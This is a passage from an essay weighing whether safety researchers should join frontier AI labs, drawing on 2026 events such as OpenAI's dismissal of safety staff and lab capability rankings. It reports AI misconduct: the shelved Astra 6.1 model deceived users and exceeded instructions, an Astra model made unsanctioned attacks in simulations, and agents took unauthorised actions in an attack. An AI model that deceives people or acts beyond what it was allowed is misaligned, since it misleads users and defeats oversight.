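The clearest gain for staff was more freedom to speak after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Anthropic admitted that summer that it had put similar clauses into some severance agreements, and began removing them. In June a group of current and former lab employees published the "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They asked companies not to punish people who raise concerns and to give them an anonymous route to the board and regulators, which SB 53 now partly requires of large developers.

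More people in safety roles lost their positions or left over the following year. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who ran its preparedness team. A former senior employee told the AI newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on how ready it was for more advanced AI, left in October 2024 and gave limits on publishing as one reason.

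### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases.

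All three wanted outsiders to see more of what happens inside the labs. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a cross-industry paper arguing that companies should keep the ability to read their models' reasoning. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to limits on models that nobody can monitor, and Korbak had researched why monitoring had become harder in OpenAI's newest models. They could also rely on Altman's public commitment, made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

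By their own accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him verbally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI objected that she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, she says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. She says that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

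OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't say what the misconduct was. It also said that the violations went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

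The two sides disagree mostly about what the rules were. Korbak and colleagues write that nothing like the Hugging Face investigation had happened before and that policies "were being developed in real time". They say they followed the company's norms at the time, and that Balesni had checked in with his managers and discussed his work with board members. OpenAI calls the same policies clear. Both could be right if the written policy forbade things everybody had been doing. In that case, staff whose job is to work with outsiders are the most exposed, because a manager who wants them gone can find a violation in their ordinary work.

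Wang's case doesn't fit the simplest story of retaliation, since the reason she reports has nothing to do with METR. One broad investigation could have found three unrelated violations, or it could have started with three people the company already wanted to remove. Outsiders can't tell which, and METR declined to comment.

In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, over a shared document. He says he had written a memo about poor security at the company, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shown to three outside researchers after removing the sensitive part. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side and noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Balesni says he also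 took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, but that does not seem to protect staff at OpenAI.

A week after the dismissals became public, OpenAI told staff in a memo that it strongly agreed with the letter's three recommendations and that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". It also said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. The letter asks for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be easier to check than the memo's assurances. A candidate for a job involving such work should ask to see one before signing.

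The three researchers say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible but almost impossible to measure. Their letter isn't hostile to the company, though. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written in a letter published on 9 September that OpenAI may have limited the Hugging Face audit, but the researchers call the company's cooperation with the auditors one of their proudest achievements.

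### Why OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is the best recent evidence that safety work there can change decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out from its tests that the first Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety framework. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work later that month, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was rated critical, the first OpenAI had placed at that level. For models with that rating, the framework required stronger safeguards during development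 and before release.

On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. The decision was expensive for the company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the decision came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

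It is hard to say how much credit safety staff deserve. Someone had to design and run the tests the model failed, and someone had to report the results to people who didn't want to hear them. OpenAI has explained what the tests found, but outsiders don't know who recommended cancelling or whether any executive objected. The staff's contribution was the tests if leaders acted as soon as they saw the results, but if leaders hesitated, staff may also have had to argue for cancelling in discussions that may never be recorded.

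The case also makes OpenAI look a little better than it should. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so leaders had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. It isn't clear what they would do about a danger that customers would never notice. The bar for release also wasn't especially high. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the Astra model already on sale carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson also notes that OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model as the one it scrapped.

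Three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, news broke that it had fired three of its safety staff. Leaders can take test results seriously and still have little patience with employees who work closely with outsiders. An engineer who wants to build tests may therefore have more job security at OpenAI than someone whose work depends on sharing information with outsiders.

### xAI and Meta

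Much less is known about the labs where resistance is probably strongest. Olson roughly counted two or three safety staff at xAI in March 2026. In January, CNN had reported that three people who led parts of the company's safety work left within a few weeks, without publicly giving reasons, shortly before a scandal over Grok producing undressed pictures of real people. A source told CNN that Elon Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. This may explain the departures, but nobody has confirmed it. If both reports are right and describe the same sort of job, xAI lost about half its safety staff in one winter.

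Their achievements are just as hard to trace. After xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, researchers at rival labs criticised it publicly, and xAI published a card the following month. An employee may have been pushing for the card all along, or the embarrassment may have been enough. The lawsuit by the engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns may eventually make more of the company's internal records public.

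Meta's safety staff are even harder to count, because Olson left the company out and Meta has disclosed no numbers. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which executives favour a safety team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company disbands the team in a reorganisation while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

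Platformer gives Meta's Frances Haugen as an example. She worked on a team that dealt with political misinformation until the company dissolved the team, and she left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents. The harm was different, but Mark Zuckerberg was in charge then and still is. Platformer's account also fits the Superalignment team well, but it fits the October dismissals poorly because OpenAI fired individuals while promising outside evaluators more access.

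Some Meta employees appear to have made progress on safety. The company's grade in the AI Safety Index rose between winter 2025 and July 2026, and it published a fuller safety framework. Someone there presumably drafted that framework and got executives to approve it, though approaching legal deadlines must have helped. Senior researchers at Meta also signed the July 2026 open letter on slowing AI development.

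There is no well-known case of a handful of safety staff greatly reducing the danger at either company. This is weaker evidence against joining than it seems, because very few people concerned about catastrophic risk have tried, and a success would probably be something the public wouldn't notice, such as a monitor running on an internal server.

### Frustration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most public resignations over safety have been from OpenAI, but in September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic. He wasn't a safety employee. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He left the industry saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

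Coxon, who has seen both labs from the inside, said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, Coxon said, understood the risks well but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be.

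Two team leaders felt able to write this while employed, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Comparing this with the October dismissals isn't fair, though, because the team leaders were giving opinions, whereas OpenAI accused its staff of mishandling information. The posts are also discouraging for anyone who believes that a lab will become safe once enough of its staff care, because by Coxon's account Anthropic had reached that point and was still in the race.

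Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, had reached a similar view. In a post, Benton does not mention a refused request or a quarrel with a manager. Benton says many colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building but feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

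Benton wanted something no employer could grant. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but that companies agreeing to restrain themselves together would risk prosecution under competition law. He also doubts that governments will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He chose METR because independent checks are meant to give outsiders that view. But METR sees only what the companies show it, and OpenAI had just disciplined one of the people who shared information with it.

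Josh Engels also went to METR, after working on safety at Google DeepMind. In January 2026 he and his DeepMind colleagues described small programs that read a model's internal activity to catch misuse, and reported that Google had used their findings in the public version of Gemini. He and Benton could have decided that their next useful job was outside a lab without having failed inside one.

Safety staff at OpenAI have quarrelled with the company over chips and rules. Anthropic's safety staff have complained mainly about the race between AI labs, and more funding for safety work wouldn't resolve that. Someone who would be content with good research conditions will probably be happier at Anthropic, but someone who wants their lab to slow down regardless of its competitors is likely to be frustrated at either company.

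### Successes that nobody sees

Lab employees' biggest documented success was collective. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the frontier labs published an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that it had 1,224 signatures soon after publication and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI. The letter popularised the term "pacing", which Wang had coined. Nolan writes that both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to the letter. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra.

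In the METR investigation, Korbak and his colleagues helped outsiders examine OpenAI's internal records of a serious attack. The resulting report by METR and Redwood Research showed how large the attack had been and how badly the agents had behaved. Otherwise, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account. One of the people who made this possible lost his job about a month later, so the case can count as both a success and a failure.

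Smaller successes rarely become public. An employee who persuades a manager to delay a launch by a week usually can't say so, because the product plans are confidential, and has little reason to embarrass the manager. Someone who leaves in anger has a story that journalists want. By Olson's count, the three people OpenAI dismissed were about 1.5% of its safety staff, and very little is known about what the rest did that year.

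Counting stories also favours small labs over large ones. If one frustrated employee in ten speaks out, a lab with 200 safety staff, a tenth of them frustrated, would produce two public complaints on average. A lab with three safety staff, all frustrated, would produce 0.3, so it would usually look better in the news despite treating its people far worse.

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose money by criticizing it, so a lack of complaints from that period is no evidence that they were content. Disputes since then are easier to learn about, which may make the company seem to have got worse even where it hasn't.

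Former employees' accounts are biased, since people who resign over a principle naturally describe their reasons as principled. Employers rarely publish details of a dismissal. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move or a better offer, and never posted about it are probably more useful sources. A candidate could ask a prospective team for the names of two or three such people, and ask each of them which of their proposals the company turned down.

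## How much does it matter whether the lab is at the frontier?

The disputes at OpenAI mattered so much because the company was building frontier models. The same dispute over chips at a lab three years behind would have endangered hardly anyone. New dangers usually appear first in the strongest models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI gave its new Astra model a critical rating for hacking. Staff at a lab a year behind can prepare for a model like that, but they have to guess how it will behave.

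Safety researchers also need strong models to experiment on, and outsiders can't always get them. Independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The public model, Fable 5, was also awkward to test because an older model could answer instead when its safeguards flagged a request. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one testing company's main benchmark. An employee with direct access to the model avoids that problem.

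The leading labs also set practices that rivals copy, as with Anthropic's weapons filters. But a trailing lab can still do harm, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can do it whether it ranks first or tenth. Being behind mostly delays the danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the same lag held for hacking, anyone could download a model as capable as Astra by about January 2027. In four months, defenders could fix some of the software such a model could attack, but do little else. A careless lab that close behind is therefore nearly as big a problem as one level with the leaders.

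### The standings in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are in front. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level. According to ProPakistani, the two companies were one point apart in June, with Fable 5 on 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 160.

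The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate Intelligence Index, which now combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge. The company's *Comparison of Models* also puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, though the 44 doesn't cover the stronger "Full" version of Muse Wonder.

Comparing these scores with earlier ones is risky because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. Meta's previous model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 48 in September, five points behind the leaders. The same model now scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. So Meta has not necessarily fallen from five points behind to 21 behind in two months.

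Ranks are safer to compare than scores, so the table below ranks the five American labs by their best model on the index at four points in 2026. The February result comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
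| 19 February | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | lower | lower |
| 12 August | 1st | joint 2nd | lower | lower | joint 2nd |
| 4 September | joint 1st | joint 1st | 7th | 3rd | 4th |
| Late November | 1st | 2nd | lower | lower | lower |

Google's position is the hardest to judge. It led by four points in February, but by September it was behind two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It has since released the Gemini 4 models, one of which leads a test of spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* with 38.3%, against 30.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 23% for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Surge sells data to AI companies, and this is one narrow test. Still, a lab that comes first on any serious test is close enough to the frontier for its safety staff to matter.

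Chinese labs are closer to the frontier than their budgets suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index when it launched in July, within three points of first place. The average gap Epoch found, four months, was equivalent to eight points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

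### Did xAI drop out of the race?

xAI is the lab where this question matters most, since it has a failing safety grade and, on Olson's count, two or three safety staff. People have described it as a company with vast computing power and also as one that has lost its founding team and its place at the frontier.

xAI's Colossus cluster has more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web (2026), and Epoch AI's September ranking lists its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. But a company can own chips without using them to train its own models. A deal with Anthropic that SpaceX announced in May led Krietzberg (2026) to ask, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, whether Musk was leaving the frontier race to rent out computing power instead.

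Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March that nine of Musk's 11 xAI cofounders had left, and by 28 March The Next Web reported that all 11 had. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations up.

The claim about the frontier was true in spring but out of date by August. Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on that summer's version of the Intelligence Index. In July the company released Grok 4.5, trained with Cursor, a coding start-up that SpaceX had bought (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It scored 54. Grok 4.6 followed about a month later and scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model at the time and two points behind Anthropic's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both SpaceX and Meta as having long been stuck in the second tier.

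Since its recovery, xAI is best described as a close follower that can reach the front group for a few weeks at a time. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would beat every current model, but by late November Anthropic and OpenAI held the top places.

Chips and money evidently let a company replace its founders faster than most people expected. A candidate who turned xAI down in April because it had fallen out of the race would have been proved wrong within four months. But chips and money don't guarantee a good model. Kimi K3, from a company with far less money, came out eight days after Grok 4.5 and scored three points higher, so a candidate who joined xAI because of Colossus alone would have been relying on a weak predictor.

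The rebuilding could help a safety hire, because adding a monitor is easier while engineers are writing a system than after many teams depend on it. It could also leave the newcomer with no colleagues who remember why an earlier safeguard existed. Weak safeguards matter more in a cheap model because it is likely to reach more people, and Grok 4.6 cost over 60% less per token than Claude Opus 5.

### Weakest link or best shot?

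Whether a safety hire should go to the leader or to a careless follower depends on how the labs' separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the general problem for public goods, which are things like flood protection that everybody benefits from whoever pays. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually added up each person's contribution to get the total, and described two other rules. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, the total X can be:

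- the sum, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, as when people give money to a lighthouse;
- the minimum, which Hirshleifer called the weakest-link rule, as when neighbours each maintain a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest;
- the maximum, the best-shot rule, as when several teams look for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

Deliberate misuse comes closest to a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose which model to ask. Suppose four equally capable models block 95%, 95%, 60% and 50% of dangerous requests. An attacker who knows this will use the last one, so improving either of the first two achieves nothing. If a safety hire raises the last model from 50% to 90%, the attacker will move to the model that blocks 60%, so protection rises by ten percentage points rather than 40.

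FAR.AI's test found weak safeguards at both xAI and Google, so fixing Grok's alone would have left Gemini vulnerable. Open-weight models are even less protected, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. A better filter at xAI may therefore help only for the few months until a downloadable model is equally capable, though that time is still valuable if defenders use it.

The pure weakest-link rule assumes that attackers can easily find and access the model with the worst safeguards, but real attackers make mistakes and have habits. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) covers "weaker-link" cases, which lie between simply adding up contributions and Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. Misuse is probably one of these cases, so improving a lab that is already careful has some value, but less than improving a careless one.

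Accidents work differently, because nobody picks the weakest lab. If a misaligned model escaping from any one lab would be a catastrophe, each lab adds its own risk. Suppose a careless lab has a 10% chance of causing such an accident and a careful one has a 2% chance, independently. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%. Cutting the careless lab's risk by one percentage point lowers that to 10.8%, and cutting the careful lab's risk by one point lowers it to 10.9%, so it hardly matters which lab makes that reduction.

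The claim that one failure is enough favours the careless lab only if risk is easier to reduce there. That should usually be true, because nobody there has taken the obvious precautions yet, but resistance from the lab's leaders could cancel that advantage.

Exportable research is closest to Hirshleifer's best-shot case, so staff who do it should go wherever the best version is likely to come from, which will often be a lab with the strongest models. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people leave the work to others most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. A careless lab is therefore likely to do too little exportable research, skipping what Anthropic will publish anyway.

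People in a weakest-link game keep up their contributions because they lose when the total falls. A company has less reason to keep up its own, because it may bear very little of the damage when its model helps a criminal.

### If the first lab decides everything

Some people expect that whichever lab first builds AI far beyond human ability will settle the outcome for everyone. On that view, the safety of labs behind the leader hardly matters. This resembles the best-shot rule, except that the lab that counts is the fastest one, even if a slower lab is much safer.

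This is right only if a small lead grows into one that nobody can close, most plausibly because AI begins to speed up its own development. The leader must also be able to prevent a disaster at a rival, or at least protect people from it. Otherwise, a careless lab that reaches the same capabilities six months later can still cause one.

Model rankings so far give little support to the first assumption. Fable 5.2's clear lead on Epoch's index lasted about a week, and in July the top three models came from three different labs. But self-improving AI would change how leads develop, so earlier evidence may not count for much. Someone who holds this view should weight each lab by its chance of building self-improving AI first, which in late 2026 favors Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone mainly worried about misuse over the next few years has more reason to consider xAI or Google.

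### A job lasts longer than a lead

Google went from first to seventh on the Intelligence Index in less than seven months. xAI gained 23 points between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, no Anthropic model topped Epoch's index until Fable 5 in June 2026, so someone who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024 to work at the leading lab would have waited almost two years for it to lead again.

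According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, so an eight-point gap now represents fewer months of progress than it used to.

These swings are shorter than the time a newcomer needs to learn a company's systems and get a safeguard into use. For a job of two to four years, a lab's rank on the day of the offer is therefore nearly useless as a guide, and its chance of staying within a few months of the leader matters more. Suppose a careful lab would stay that close for all 36 months of a three-year job and a careless one for only 18. If work counts only during those months, the careless lab must offer more than twice the impact per month to be the better choice.

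Anthropic and OpenAI were in the top three at all four dates in the table, while the labs ranked below them kept changing. A candidate can fairly safely bet that one of those two will still be near the front in 2028. A candidate considering Meta or xAI would be betting that the owner will keep funding the work, and could ask how much of the company's computing power goes to training its own models and how much it rents out.

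## What harm could joining do, and does it differ between labs?

Joining a lab may speed up the AI race or give the company credibility it hasn't earned. It may also change how dangerous the employee thinks AI is. Some of this harm occurs at any lab, and the rest depends on the lab.

### Which harms cancel out?

Harms that would be the same at two labs don't affect a candidate's choice between them. For instance, taking a job at either lab keeps a capable person away from the government bodies and nonprofits that check on the labs, and it suggests to undecided friends that lab work is respectable. The comparison depends only on how much joining each lab would reduce risk, minus the harm specific to that lab.

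The shared harm still counts against both labs when the alternative is a job outside them. Suppose, in invented units, that joining lab A has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 2, joining lab B has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 1, and the shared harm is 7. Joining A then scores −1 and joining B scores −2, so A is the better lab, but the candidate should take neither job.

People who oppose all lab jobs usually think c is very large. Most of the argument over Anthropic and its rivals is about b and h, so the two debates can go on for years without overlapping.

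### Does safety work speed up AI?

Safety roles probably speed up AI less than most lab jobs do, but they can still speed it up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots that people wanted to use, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says experts disagree sharply about which research does.

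According to the guide, the biggest acceleration will probably come from training larger models on more data, and less will come from work done after that training. Most implementation work is done after training, which is reassuring. But better products attract investment, which pays for larger models.

A safety fix speeds up a lab most when the lab would otherwise have waited. OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1 partly because the model was deceptive, so an employee who had fixed the deception in time might have got it released. A lab with no procedure for holding back a dangerous model would have released it anyway, so the same fix would have made the model safer without bringing its release forward.

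Suppose releasing a flawed model would do 100 units of harm. If nobody fixes the flaw, the lab releases the model with probability s, so the expected harm is 100s. If someone fixes it, the lab always releases the model and a share r of the harm remains, so the expected harm is 100r. The fix therefore reduces expected harm only when r is smaller than s.

| | Expected harm with no fix | With a fix that removes 40% of the harm | With a fix that removes 90% |
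|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab, releases flawed models 50% of the time | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Careless lab, releases them 95% of the time | 95 | 60 | 10 |

The weak fix helps at the careless lab but does harm at the careful one, where it gives managers a reason to release the model. The strong fix helps at both, though it helps the careless lab's users more. This comparison is a little unfair to the careful lab, because a model it holds back can still do harm. Staff may use it internally, and the company will probably repair and release it a few months later anyway. Still, anyone joining a careful lab should ask who decides when a fix is good enough, since the people who built it may be under pressure to say it is.

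### Helping the leader or the follower

Safety work that makes models more useful also affects when each lab gets dangerous capabilities. Suppose that in 24 months a careful lab will build a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and that a careless lab will do so in 30. If a hire saves the careful lab two months, the capability first appears in month 22, but the gap before the careless lab has it grows from six months to eight. If the hire saves the careless lab two months instead, the capability still first appears in month 24, and the gap shrinks to four months.

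Whether it is worse to speed up the careful lab or the careless one depends on what the careful lab does with its lead. Eight months spent warning software makers and fixing flaws could justify the dangerous capability arriving earlier. If the lab spends those months selling the model and training the next one, the earlier arrival does only harm. If the careless lab is already ahead, speeding it up brings the capability forward and lengthens the period in which only a careless company has it.

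The example also makes the doubtful assumption that the follower's date doesn't change when the leader speeds up. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in about August, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company has significantly accelerated the race. According to the letter, Anthropic advanced the frontier itself and put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers distilled its models (trained their own models on its outputs). If the follower gains one month for every two the leader gains, the hire in the example lengthens the gap by only a month, and both labs arrive sooner.

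By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was unsure at first whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh came to worry about how rarely anything outweighed that reason.

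80,000 Hours accepts a version of that reason. It suggests that an unusually responsible company that moves faster might reduce the danger from less cautious ones, but only if such a company exists. Zarkesh replies that this condition gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to defend. In November OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh took this as a real gesture towards a shared way of slowing down, and fears that Anthropic will find it hard to trust.

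The letter also credits Anthropic with sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic, so Zarkesh's overall verdict is a judgement by someone who saw only one of the three companies from inside. The point about incentives is easier to accept, and it applies most to the lab with the strongest safety culture, because a careless lab doesn't need to believe its rivals are less ethical to justify going fast.

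According to 80,000 Hours, a job offer is a sign that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, so "someone else would do the work anyway" is a weak reason to dismiss these harms, as some candidates do. The advantage over the runner-up that makes a careless lab attractive therefore also increases the harm the candidate could do there. For example, a gifted engineer whom xAI couldn't easily replace would improve its safeguards more than the runner-up would, but would also do more to make Grok useful.

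### Whose reputation does a hire improve?

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to the public. Ellen applies this to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alike, but the effect probably differs in size between them.

Anthropic already has many respected safety researchers, so one more changes few people's opinion of it. But its reputation affects a lot, including where people worried about AI choose to work and how urgently legislators treat the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Outsiders easily assume that a lab with a better safety culture than its competitors is good enough. One commenter in an online debate guessed that Anthropic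 does 75 units of harm per dollar for every 100 an average lab does. They also gave a significant chance, though below half, that Anthropic does the most harm of any lab, because a false sense of security could prevent good regulation.

xAI has the opposite problem. A first well-known safety hire might be the only evidence the company has, and it could point to that person whenever a regulator or reporter asked who was in charge of catastrophic risk. Most people who follow the subject wouldn't be fooled, given the company's failing grades. The cover would work best on those who don't follow it closely.

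The misplaced trust in Anthropic comes from hundreds of people together, so one person can do little to reduce it by staying away. At xAI, a single famous hire could create such trust. A little-known engineer adds very little credibility to either company, and can give this harm less weight than someone as well known as Carlsmith has to.

Carlsmith wrote his long post about joining Anthropic partly to limit how far people would read the move as an endorsement. He told readers that he didn't agree with all of the company's past behaviour and might have pushed harder for regulation. He also admitted that the signal was partly accurate, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some competitors. A post like this is a good remedy for people who already have readers. If a lab doesn't let new employees publish one, the company will give the only account of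 why they joined.

### The view that the differences are too small to matter

On 8 October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He makes no exception for any lab. He writes that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. He thinks the companies' safety efforts haven't slowed the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim, which he attributes to each American company, that it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally.

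Bengio was recruiting these people as well as warning them. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. There is no sign that his recruiting motivated the warning. He turned to reducing AI risk after ChatGPT came out, years before LawZero existed.

The bluntest form of this view gives every engineer who asks about a lab job the same answer, which is no. Labs mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, so on this view they will also use safety work to improve the next model or to excuse it. Even a test for a dangerous ability can become a target to train towards. The usual reasons for joining fare no better:

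- Someone who hopes to sound the alarm will probably be too junior to see the crucial evidence. They can also do it only once, and what convinces them may not convince a politician.
- Someone who hopes to steer the company has to gain influence without adopting its outlook, then push against its finances and survive the backlash.
- Someone who wants to learn should notice that a machine-learning researcher good enough for a lab to hire can already do strong research elsewhere.

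On this argument, the most reckless company sets the pace, so it hardly matters which of the others a person joins. Benton came close to this view when he wrote that the problem "is not about one particular company".

Much of this concerns c, the harm that all lab jobs share. "None of them is prepared" means that every lab falls below a certain standard, but not how far below. Two bridges can both be unsafe when one will collapse this winter and the other in thirty years. Someone who accepts Bengio's argument has a reason to turn down both labs, but no reason to think that the two jobs would do equal good or equal harm. The differences would be too small to matter only if competition also made the labs behave alike. It has done so for promises to pause, but much less for disclosure or safeguards against weapons requests.

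Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that lab employees have vastly more information and resources than the public. This reason is stronger at some labs than at others. It applies to a safety researcher with plenty of computing power and access to the newest models, but much less to an isolated employee who can't see the company's main project.

Carlsmith replies more generally that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. He adds in a footnote that this exercise has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. But he doesn't treat the answer as decisive. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much more likely to do net harm, and he believes they are right to be there.

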